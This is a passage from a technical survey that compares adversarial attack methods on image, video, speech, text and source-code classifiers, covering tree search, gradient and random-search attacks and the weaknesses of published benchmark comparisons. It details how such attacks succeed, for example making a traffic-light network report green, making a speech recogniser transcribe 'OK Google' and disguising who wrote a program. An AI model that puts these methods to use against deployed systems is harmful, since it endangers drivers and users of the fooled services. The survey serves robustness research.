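Wu and colleagues obtained DeepGame's result with grey-box features and an inadmissible version of A*, not with MCTS. This version multiplies the estimate of the remaining distance by a constant. If one image has three changed pixels and an estimated remaining distance of 0.5, and another has four changed pixels and an estimate of 0.2, ordinary A* compares 3.5 with 4.2 and expands the first image. With a constant of 10, the totals are 8 and 6, so the search expands the second, which is closer to a change of class. As the constant grows, the search behaves more like a greedy search, which always continues from the image with the smallest confidence margin. Unlike ordinary A*, the inadmissible version is not guaranteed to find the nearest adversarial example on the grid.

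JSMA is greedy as well, yet it changed over five times as many pixels on MNIST. One likely reason is that JSMA uses derivatives to predict the effect of a change, while DeepGame makes the change and runs the network. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but these attacks move a pixel by up to its full range. Suppose raising pixel P lowers the correct class's score steeply at first but levels off after a drop of 0.05, while raising pixel Q has no effect at first but eventually lowers the score by 0.3. JSMA would choose P, but a search that tries both pixels at full brightness would choose Q.

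L0-TRE also measures changes, but only once, to rank the pixels. In this comparison it tried two values for each pixel of the original image, or 1,568 images for an MNIST digit. DeepGame measures again after each change. That should help when the effect of one pixel depends on others, and it may explain why DeepGame needed 6.11 pixels on MNIST while L0-TRE needed 10.85. On CIFAR-10, changing two or three pixels is usually enough, so there are fewer changes that could make the original ranking inaccurate.

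Much of L0-TRE's speed comes from processing all these images in parallel. Ruan and colleagues report that doing this on a graphics card made it 38 times faster on MNIST and 93 times faster on CIFAR-10. Without it, the average times of 0.17 and 0.25 seconds would be about 6 and 23 seconds, slower than DeepGame. Gradient attacks can process many images at once, but they have to run the steps for each image in sequence.

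DLV and SafeCV were the two tools that used MCTS. Wu and colleagues ran DLV in a two-player mode with SIFT features, which is closer to SafeCV than to DLV's original layer-by-layer search. Both tools changed more pixels than CW on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, DLV matched CW's average of 3.52 pixels but took ten times as long.

### The same attack in two papers

Three of the attacks appear in both L0 comparisons, and their results differ widely:

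| Attack and images | Wicker and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCV, MNIST | 14.1 | 27.96 |
| CW, MNIST | 8.5 | 7.07 |
| JSMA, MNIST | 17 or 20 | 33.86 |
| SafeCV, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 9.19 |
| CW, CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 3.52 |
| JSMA, CIFAR-10 | 25 or 20 | 19.61 |

The average number of pixels SafeCV changed on MNIST doubled from one paper to the next. The networks and images were different, and SafeCV had less time in the second test, an average of 12 seconds instead of up to a minute. The order of the three attacks is the same in both papers, which gives some confidence in the ranking. The sizes of the gaps between them are much less certain, since SafeCV changed 1.7 times as many pixels as CW on MNIST in one paper and four times as many in the other.

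Running times vary just as much. Ruan and colleagues tested the same six tools with nearly the same settings and found L0-TRE 18 times faster than JSMA on MNIST, 100 times faster than CW and 1,050 times faster than DLV. These factors agree with Wu and colleagues' table, but for SafeCV Ruan and colleagues report a factor of 357, while the table implies 73. With L0-TRE at 0.17 seconds, a factor of 357 means about 61 seconds for SafeCV, so SafeCV probably used its full minute in Ruan and colleagues' test and stopped early in Wu and colleagues' test.

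### A gradient-based search for video

The group's next study, *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019), replaced MCTS with a gradient-based search. It applied the optical-flow version of the cooperative game to a network that recognises actions in videos. Wu and Kwiatkowska kept A* for the lower bound. For the upper bound, they followed the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the flow, aiming to change the class with as small a change to the flow as possible. They do not say why they dropped MCTS, but the size of the input is a likely reason, since each frame has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and a video has many frames.

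They did not use backpropagation to obtain this gradient. They changed one pixel of a frame at a time and measured what happened, which took about 30 minutes per frame. Their formula multiplies two ratios for each pixel:

(change in loss / change in features) × (change in features / change in flow)

The features are the output of the network's convolutional part, which processes each frame separately. Wu and Kwiatkowska present them as the link between the flow and the loss. But the change in features cancels out in the ratios they define, leaving the change in loss per unit of change in the flow. The search therefore needs measurements of the loss but no derivatives inside the network, which makes it closer to grey-box than to white-box.

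For a hammer-throw video, the upper bound was an L2 distance of 5,670 after 20 iterations, and A* reached a lower bound of 53 after 1,000 iterations. For a gymnastics video, the upper bound was 2,100 and the lower bound was 147. These distances are between optical flows, so they can't be compared with the distances for images. Wu and Kwiatkowska did not run MCTS or a standard attack on the same videos, so the study does not show how much the gradient helped.

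### Newer sparse gradient attacks

Gradient attacks that change few pixels have developed since CW's L0 attack of 2016, but they still have to work around L0's lack of a useful derivative. Limiting the L1 distance instead does not force an attack to concentrate its changes in a few pixels, because an L1 distance of 1 could be one pixel going from black to white or 784 pixels changing by 0.0013 each.

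Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function of the changes δᵢ:

δ₁² / (δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ² / (δₙ² + σ)

σ-zero sets σ = 0.001, so a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a pixel, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Gradient descent can lower the sum of these values by shrinking the small changes, but it tends to leave many of them close to zero instead of exactly zero. After each step, σ-zero therefore sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image is adversarial, which removes more changes, and falls while it is not.

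σ-zero also avoids CW's search for the constant c. Its loss is at least 1 while the network classifies the image correctly and 0 once it does not, and the smooth count, divided by the number of input values, never exceeds 1. The attack therefore alternates between finding an adversarial example and making it sparser, and it keeps the sparsest one it has found.

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero against 11 other sparse attacks on 18 networks, most trained to resist attacks. They used the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They report that σ-zero succeeded more often, changed fewer values and ran faster than the other attacks, and that it always reached 100% success when it could change enough values. They mainly compare median distances and count a failed attack as an infinite distance. An attack therefore cannot improve its result by failing on hard images,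 as it can in the DeepGame comparison.

*Sparse-PGD* (2024), one of the competitors, adapts PGD to L0 by optimising a mask that marks which pixels may change. It can also limit the number of changed groups of pixels, such as patches. This resembles a limit on how many features Player I may pick, except that Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to choose the groups.

Cinà and colleagues name neither CW's L0 attack nor any tree search as a competitor, so no series of comparisons connects DeepGame's 6.11 pixels with σ-zero's results. The networks are also too different to compare the numbers directly. The amount of computation is easier to compare. σ-zero ran for 1,000 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, or 2,000 passes in total. When DeepGame's A* expands one MNIST image, it runs the network on up to 1,568 new images. Changing six pixels takes at least six expansions, and six expansions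 can require up to about 9,400 forward passes. DeepGame can run many of these in parallel, so it need not be slower, but it does more computation. The number of passes per expansion also grows with image size, while a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all pixels.

### AttackBench and the best known distance

The problems with these comparisons are common in research on attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) reports that papers test on different networks, use faulty or inconsistent implementations, and give some attacks more computation than others. Limiting iterations does not make a test fair, because some iterations need more passes through the network than others, and some attacks restart or tune their own settings. AttackBench counts every forward and backward pass and stops each attack at a common limit. It then keeps the best adversarial example found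 so far, even if the attack would have returned a later, worse one.

AttackBench tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, in over 800 configurations. Only a few attacks outperformed the rest. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and the tests uncovered five programming errors. Differences like those between the two SafeCV results are therefore not unusual.

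AttackBench scores an attack by how close it comes to the best distance that any of the attacks found for each image. Suppose there are three images, all classified correctly at first, and the best distances are 1, 2 and 3. The largest of these, 3, serves as the limit, and a failure also counts as 3. An attack with distances of 1.5 and 2 that fails on the third image has an average of 2.17, while the best attacks combined have an average of 2. The score is the share of the possible improvement on 3 that the attack achieves:

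(3 − 2.17) / (3 − 2) = 0.83

The failure on the third image does not lower this attack's score, because a distance of 3 would have counted the same. A score of 1 means that no other attack did better on any of the images, but smaller distances may still exist. If a tree search found an adversarial example for the first image at a distance of 0.5, the attack's score would fall to 0.71 even though its own results had not changed. AttackBench covers only gradient attacks, so an adversarial example that all of them miss does not affect any score.

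### How far from the true minimum?

A complete verifier can find the true minimum distance for a small network. Nicholas Carlini, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill did this in 2017 with the verifier Reluplex and a binary search, according to Wu and colleagues. Each check halves the range where the minimum can lie, so ten checks narrow a range of 0.4 to about 0.0004. An attack's error is the difference between the distance it finds and the true minimum. The networks in the comparisons above were far too large for Reluplex.

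The L0 results in Wu and colleagues' table put a lower bound on the tools' errors, because the true minimum for an image is never greater than the smallest distance any tool found. If all the tools succeeded on the same images in each dataset, the true average on MNIST is at most DeepGame's 6.11, so CW's 7.07 is at least 16% too high and L0-TRE's average at least 78%. On CIFAR-10 the true average is at most L0-TRE's 2.62, so CW's is at least 34% too high and DeepGame's at least 9%. No tool in the table was close to the minimum on both datasets, though CW might have been with more iterations, which Wu and colleagues did not try.

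Exhaustive search can confirm small L0 distances directly. To show that two changed pixels are the minimum for an 8-bit MNIST digit, a program has to rule out every single-pixel change, which takes a fraction of a second at a million images per second. On CIFAR-10, each of the 1,024 pixels can take 256³ colours, so the same check covers about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ images and takes nearly five hours at that speed. Checking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images this way would be slow, but checking a sample is feasible, and the method would work on a network of any size.

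### When the gradient misleads

A gradient attack can fail because a defence hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a defence for the four-pixel classifier from the opening section rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) is already in tenths, so rounding does not change its class. Tiny changes to a pixel now have no effect on the output, so all the derivatives are zero and FGSM returns the original image.

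The defended classifier is easier to fool than the undefended one. Lowering pixels 1 and 3 by slightly more than 0.05 makes them round to 0.4 and 0.5, which puts the image in class B. The L2 distance is about 0.071, compared with 0.094 before the defence. A search with steps of 0.1, which does not use derivatives, still finds its adversarial example at a distance of 0.141. That is about twice the distance needed, but it shows that the defence has failed.

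Very large logits can also mask the gradient, which made defensive distillation look strong until Carlini and Wagner broke it. If the four-pixel classifier multiplies its logits by 100, every image keeps its class, but the original image's logit for A rises from 0.4 to 40. The confidence in A is then so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are zero, so FGSM again leaves the image unchanged. CW still works because it uses the logits directly.

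DeepGame's A* and L0-TRE would also have trouble here, because both look for changes that lower the network's confidence. A step of 0.1 in the harmful direction for pixel 1, 2 or 4 leaves the rounded confidence at 1, and only a step in pixel 3 lowers it visibly. On a larger network, there might be no single change with a visible effect. The random plays of MCTS do not have this problem, because their reward depends only on the final class and the distance. With SIFT features, the whole search can run without confidence scores, but it then has little to guide it until a random play reaches another class.

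None of this has been properly tested. The DLV, SafeCV and DeepGame comparisons used only undefended networks, and the tests of σ-zero included many defended networks but no tree search. Many of those defended networks had undergone adversarial training. Apart from any masking, this would make a tree search harder, because it tends to push adversarial examples further from the original image, and each additional pixel that has to change adds a level to the tree.

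## Finding adversarial inputs without gradients

An attacker may be unable to use gradients because the network runs behind an online service that returns only its outputs, or because the input is a sentence or a program, which the attacker cannot change by a small amount in a chosen direction. Tree search works in both cases because it needs only a list of allowed changes and a score. Simple random search has the same requirements, but three of the five tree-search studies below do not compare their tool with it.

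### Traffic lights

SafeCV fooled the network that had won the Nexar challenge, a competition to recognise traffic lights in more than 18,000 dashboard photographs, by changing an average of 4.85 colour channels. The network labels each photograph "red", "green" or "no traffic light" with more than 90% accuracy. Wicker and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 of the photographs using only the network's outputs. For the 500 photographs that the network did not already label green, the targeted search for "green" needed an average of 3.23 changes and took 0.21 seconds for each photograph. In one case, changing one pixel made the network label a red light green with 90% confidence.

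A SafeCV move changes all three channels of a pixel, so if 3.23 is a number of channels, most of the 500 photographs needed only one pixel changed.

The untargeted changes were larger on average than the targeted ones, but the untargeted average also covers the 500 photographs that started out green. On the other photographs, an untargeted search should need no more changes than a targeted one, since it accepts any wrong label, including green. If those photographs needed at most 3.23 changes on average, the green ones needed at least 6.47. The network was apparently twice as hard to push away from green as towards it, which is a safety problem in a car because a false green is more dangerous than a missed one.

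These results show that the network is fragile, but not that finding its weak spots requires a tree search. A photograph has 12,544 pixels, and SafeCV can turn each one fully on or off, which gives 25,088 single-pixel moves. Wicker and colleagues report running times rather than query counts, but suppose a run tries 300 moves at random. It will succeed 99% of the time only if about 380 of the 25,088 moves work. So unless SIFT pointed to the right pixels, SafeCV's quick success suggests that changing any one of hundreds of pixels would have fooled the network, in which case random guessing would also have worked. A baseline that draws pixels from the same SIFT-based map without building a tree would show whether the tree search is needed.

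### Printed photographs

Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth argued in 2017 that adversarial examples are little threat to self-driving cars, because they stop working when the camera's distance or angle changes. Wicker and colleagues tested this on YOLO, an object-recognition network. They photographed traffic lights in Oxford, made adversarial examples from the photographs, printed one and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO misclassified the traffic lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens, and in one case as a pizza. It correctly classified the comparison photographs, presumably of a print of the unaltered image, so the printing did not cause the errors.

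One surviving example is enough to refute the claim that none survive. It does not show how often they do.

Wicker and colleagues attribute the result to SIFT, which finds the same keypoints after an image is rotated or resized. But SIFT only helped choose which pixels to change before the image was printed, and YOLO does not use it to classify a photograph of the print. SIFT's invariance therefore does not guarantee that the changed pixels will still affect YOLO's classification. If the camera moves to twice the distance, a changed pixel covers a quarter of the area and blends into its surroundings. Contrast may be a better explanation, since SafeCV sets pixels to their minimum or maximum values, and such marks should print more clearly than faint changes spread over the whole image. Printing an image with equally bright pixels in random places would test this.

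### Random search and estimated gradients

An attacker who sees confidence scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the logit changes. With two classes, the logit is the logarithm of the ratio of the two confidence scores. In the four-pixel classifier, raising pixel 1 by 0.01 raises the logit of A by 0.02, so the slope is 2. The attacker can estimate all four slopes with five queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel, and then apply FGSM.

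A single step on a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries. Much of the research on this approach therefore tries to use fewer. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes one such method, the Bandits attack, which reuses gradient estimates from earlier steps and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

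Random search methods such as SimBA don't use gradients. SimBA picks a random direction, such as a single pixel, and tries adding a fixed amount or, if that doesn't help, subtracting it instead. On the four-pixel image with a step of 0.06, each pixel takes one or two tries, so SimBA reaches class B after four to eight altered images. Only one of the 16 combinations of increases and decreases changes the class, so drawing whole combinations at random would take 16 tries on average. SimBA needs fewer because the pixels' effects add up, so it can keep each improvement and move on to the next pixel. Square Attack is similar but adds coloured squares of different sizes, which change many neighbouring pixels at once.

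Evolutionary attacks keep a population of altered inputs, combine and mutate the best ones, and repeat. The one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai introduced in 2017, evolves the position and colour of a single pixel. Sparse-RS, from 2020, uses random search to change a limited number of pixels. Both attacks limit the L0 distance from the original image, so they would be natural baselines for SafeCV on the traffic-light network.

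### A decision process with one decision

A Markov decision process is a standard description of a series of decisions. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. In September 2026, Krone and colleagues used this description for an attack they call RIBA, but their series has only one decision. The state is the original image, the action is a complete change to all its pixels, and the next state is the original image again. RIBA therefore has no sequence of moves on which a tree could branch. It works as follows:

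1. For each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, RIBA stores a mean and a spread, from which it draws a random change. It scales the changes so that none exceeds the L∞ limit.
2. It queries the target network with the altered image. The reward is the logarithm of the highest wrong-class confidence minus the logarithm of the correct class's confidence. If the network now picks a wrong class, the attack stops.
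3. A second network, the critic, uses the results so far to learn to predict the reward from the change. It has one hidden layer of six neurons.
4. RIBA adjusts the means and spreads to increase the reward that the critic predicts, and returns to step 1.

The last step does use a gradient, but it is the gradient of the attacker's own critic. For every query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the means and spreads 120 times, so it saves queries by doing more computation.

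The logarithm matters when the network is very confident. If a wrong class's confidence doubles from 0.0005 to 0.001, the raw score hardly moves, but its logarithm rises by 0.69. In a test on CIFAR-10, RIBA needed an average of 107 queries with the logarithm and 579 without it.

Krone and colleagues allowed each attack 10,000 queries per image and an L∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 0.05 on ImageNet. The table gives the success rate, then the median number of queries, with the mean in brackets. The query counts exclude failed attacks.

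| Network | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.8%, 116 (233) | 100%, 67 (147) | 100%, 50 (107) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 84.8%, 1,021 (1,567) | 99.6%, 31 (221) | 99.2%, 66 (239) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 80.4%, 690 (1,154) | 99.9%, 102 (204) | 100%, 79 (311) |

RIBA is the most efficient attack on CIFAR-10, but on Inception-v3, Square Attack needs fewer than half as many queries as RIBA for a typical image. Krone and colleagues explain that Square Attack's starting pattern was designed for convolutional networks such as Inception-v3. On ViT-B/16, which is a transformer, RIBA has a lower median query count than Square Attack but a higher mean, so it must need very many queries on some images.

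On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images, the same number as PGD, which used the gradient and ran for up to 10,000 steps. FGSM succeeded on 13.

DeepGame's A* search can need 6,144 queries to expand a CIFAR-10 image once, two for each colour channel of each pixel, while RIBA's whole attack took 107 on average. The tasks differ, though, because RIBA may change every pixel slightly, and it is easier to find many small changes that together cause a misclassification than a few pixels that do so by themselves.

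### Tree search against random choice at equal queries

*Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) directly compares tree search with random choice in speech recognition. The attack alters a recording so that the network DeepSpeech transcribes it as a phrase of the attacker's choice, such as "OK Google". A two-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has 32,000 values, so estimating the slope for every value once would take about 32,000 queries. But few of the slopes matter, as only 5% of the values had a slope at least 80% as large as the largest one.

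Their attack, MGSA, uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for these values. The root of the tree is the set of all 32,000 values, and its branches are smaller sets, not successive changes to the recording. The search splits a set at random into eight parts and scores each part by changing samples of its values together and measuring the effect. It then moves to the part with the best score, after adding a bonus for parts it has rarely visited. Once a set is small enough, MGSA adds it to a list. After several rounds, MGSA estimates which way to change the values in the best sets on the list, alters the recording slightly and starts again.

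With 50,000 queries per recording, MGSA succeeded on 79% of the 200 test recordings when it used the tree and on 71% when it chose values at random, a difference of 16 recordings. The 79% is the best result among several settings of the tree, so the typical advantage is probably smaller. In a separate test, adding the tree to a basic version of the attack reduced the number of queries by 22%.

The advantage may be modest because of how the tree splits its sets. A random eighth of the recording contains about 200 of the 1,600 important values, give or take 13, so the first choice among eight parts is close to random. The choice matters more near the bottom of the tree, where a set of seven values may contain none of the important ones or several. Wang and colleagues also report that the attack using the tree progressed slowly at first and overtook random choice later, when few useful values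 remained.

Both versions estimate gradients once they have chosen their values, so the test compares two ways of choosing those values within one attack, not a complete tree-search attack with a complete random one. The full version of MGSA succeeded on 98% of the recordings from one collection and 99% from another. Two evolutionary methods, a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm (which moves a population of candidates towards the best ones found so far), usually failed on the same task even with 300,000 queries.

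### Replacing words

A text classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. The network has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but a small step away from the embedding of "good" usually lands on a point that is not the embedding of any word. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, therefore search over whole words. Two of them, Wu and Kwiatkowska, had also worked on DeepGame.

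At each level of the tree, La Malfa and colleagues' search picks one more word to replace. It draws 1,000 replacements from the words with the nearest embeddings and queries the network with each. The reward is the largest drop in the network's confidence in the original class. They found that the largest drop worked slightly better than the average, which could hide one effective replacement among many useless ones. SafeCV and DeepGame average their results, so they could have the same problem. A filter removes replacements that do not fit the grammar, such as a verb in place of a noun.

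The table shows the percentage of texts for which the search found an adversarial example, using 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings. The last column shows the time for one-word replacements.

| Texts | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 39.7 | 43.8 | 52.0 | 57.5 | 40 |
| AG News | 22.4 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 19 |
| SST film-review sentences | 81.1 | 89.4 | 96.4 | 97.6 | 12 |
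| NEWS | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 76 |

Most of the successful attacks change only one word, which doesn't require a tree search. An SST sentence has 17 words on average, so with 1,000 candidates per word, a simple loop can try every one-word replacement in about 17,000 queries. The first level of the tree uses the same number of queries, but if its draws are independent, they cover only about 63% of the candidates.

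Replacing two words instead of one raises the number of possibilities to 136 million, because there are 136 pairs with a million combinations each. The multi-word percentages are estimated from random replacements, which may explain why the figure for NEWS falls when the search can replace a third word.

Greedy search is the obvious alternative. It makes the best single-word replacement, keeps it and looks for the next, which takes about 62,000 queries to replace four words of a 17-word sentence. Beam search keeps several of the best versions at each stage, and would need about 467,000 queries with ten versions. La Malfa and colleagues do not compare their search with either.

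Some of the successes may not be mistakes by the network. In "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", the search replaced "horrible" and "horribly" with "gratifying" and "decently", and the network's classification changed from negative to positive. A human reader might also judge the new sentence differently. GloVe places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, and "good" and "bad" often do. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a replacement keeps the meaning would require a method that accounts for context.

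They also compute lower bounds by tracking ranges of values through the network, as branch-and-bound verifiers do. For SST with GloVe, the average lower bound is 0.7% of the greatest possible distance between two embeddings. The successful replacements found by the search had an average distance of about 5.4%, or about eight times the average lower bound. These averages cover different sets of words, but the gap is far smaller than the factor of 237 between DeepGame's bounds for an MNIST digit. With a small embedding, the lower bound for a word in some IMDB reviews exceeded the greatest possible distance, which proves that replacing that word alone cannot change the class.

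### Rewriting source code

Some classifiers identify who wrote a program from the programmer's habits, such as preferring one kind of loop. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) attacks two such classifiers. One is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. The votes change only when some feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

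The other classifier is a recurrent network, which has a gradient, but the gradient is of little use. It shows how the output depends on features such as keyword frequency, and there is generally no way to construct a working program from a desired list of features. Each edit also changes many features at once. Successful attacks on the random forest typically altered about half of its features while changing fewer than five lines of code.

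The attack uses 36 transformations designed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, such as turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, replacing one output command with another and renaming variables. Each node of the tree is a version of the program. From a chosen node, the search tries random sequences of up to five transformations and records the classifier's score for each result. Because every version has a score, the search does not have to extend a sequence until the class changes. It selects children by alternating between three rules instead of using the UCT formula. The rules pick the child with the highest average score, the fewest visits or the most varied scores. The search then keeps the child with the best average and discards the rest, as SafeCV does.

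Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on programs that 204 people had written for the same eight tasks in a programming competition. Before the attack, the random forest identified 90.4% of the authors and the recurrent network 88.4%. The attack hid the author from both in 99% of cases. They also used the attack to make the code of each of 20 programmers look like the work of each of the others. This succeeded in 77.3% of attempts against the random forest and 81.3% against the network when the attacker had two sample files by the target, and in 71.2% and 69.1% without samples. The altered programs gave the same outputs as the originals on the competition's test data. Fifteen people who tried to tell altered files from originals were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

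Tree search suits programs better than images in one respect, because the order of transformations to a program can matter when one makes another possible. For example, turning a "while" loop into a "for" loop creates a place where a variable declaration can be moved.

Quiring and colleagues argue that hill climbing, a greedy search that looks only one step ahead, would fail because a single transformation often leaves the score unchanged. This is plausible for a random forest, but they did not test it. For some files, adding an "include" line, which loads a code library, was enough to hide the author, and hill climbing would have found that too. Random sequences of five transformations can also get past a stretch where the score does not change, even if no tree records the results. It is therefore unclear how much the tree contributed to the success.

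### Test coverage

Software testers measure how much of a program their tests exercise, and researchers have developed similar measures for neural networks. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) uses Monte Carlo tree search to generate images that increase such measures. In its game, which resembles SafeCV's, Player I picks one of nine regions of an image, Player II changes that region's contrast or brightness or blurs it, and the reward is the increase in coverage.

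The DeepSmartFuzzer paper compares its tool with DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, which alter images at random. Each tool was to add about 1,000 images to the test set. The tools differed most on a measure that counts images whose activations in the second-to-last layer are unlike those of all earlier images. On LeNet-1, a small MNIST network, DeepSmartFuzzer found 205 such images, DeepHunter 29 and TensorFuzz fewer than one on average. On a CIFAR-10 network, the numbers were 42, 16 and 0. The gaps were much smaller on most of the other measures, and DeepHunter led on one of them on LeNet-4.

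This comparison holds the number of images roughly constant, but not the number of queries. DeepSmartFuzzer's settings let it try up to 200 altered batches of images before it keeps the best one. A tool that picks the best of 200 random alterations would also beat one that keeps the first one that increases coverage. DeepSmartFuzzer also changes parts of an image while its competitors change the whole image, which could explain some of the difference.

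Between 6% and 18% of the images the tree search generated for LeNet-1 were adversarial, depending on the coverage measure. Demir and colleagues do not give this percentage for the random tools, so it is unknown whether tree search finds more errors than random search. They mention that when no alteration increased coverage, every reward was zero and the tree search behaved much like a random one.

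### When a tree should help

Tree search is most useful when changes work only in combination and applying part of the combination already changes the score. Suppose an attacker has 36 transformations, and only the sequence A, B, C changes the predicted class. Applying A alone does not affect the score, but applying A and then B raises it.

- Random sequences of three succeed once in 36³ = 46,656 tries on average.
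- Greedy search sees 36 equal scores after the first step, so it has a 1 in 36 chance of picking A.
- Beam search with ten versions keeps A with a probability of 28%, because it too has to choose among equal scores.
- A search that looks two steps ahead needs at most 36² = 1,296 tries to notice the rise after A and B, and 36 more to find C.

Monte Carlo tree search can detect the rise in score because it plays random continuations from each branch. If the score changed only once all three transformations were in place, the search would have no signal to guide it and would do no better than trying random sequences. If each transformation raised the score by itself, greedy search would find all three in about 100 queries.

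The number of possible moves also matters. In the next table, we assume that an SST sentence has 17 words, with 1,000 candidates for each word, and that DeepSmartFuzzer has one setting for each of its three alterations.

| Input | Options for the first move | Moves in a row | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test image (DeepSmartFuzzer) | 27 | 4 | 531,441 |
| Program (Quiring and colleagues) | 36 | 5 | 60 million |
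| MNIST digit (DeepGame) | 1,568 | 5 | 9.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| SST sentence (La Malfa and colleagues) | 17,000 | 4 | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ |

At 1,000 evaluations a second, a computer could try every sequence for the test image in nine minutes and every sequence for the program in 17 hours. The MNIST digit would take about 300,000 years. Tree search is most useful in cases like the program, where trying every sequence for each input would take too long but a search can still cover a useful share of them.

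Evaluations also have to be fast. Searching the first level of La Malfa and colleagues' tree takes 25,000 queries for a 25-word sentence, which would take about seven hours if an online service answered one query a second. At that rate, RIBA's average attack on CIFAR-10 would take less than two minutes.

Quiring and colleagues tested a way to avoid querying the original random forest during the search. They trained a substitute on other files by the same programmers, ran the whole search on it, and submitted only the result to the original. Of the altered programs that fooled the substitute, 79% also fooled the original. Overall, the attack successfully imitated the chosen programmer 52% of the time, although each classifier had only three training files per person.
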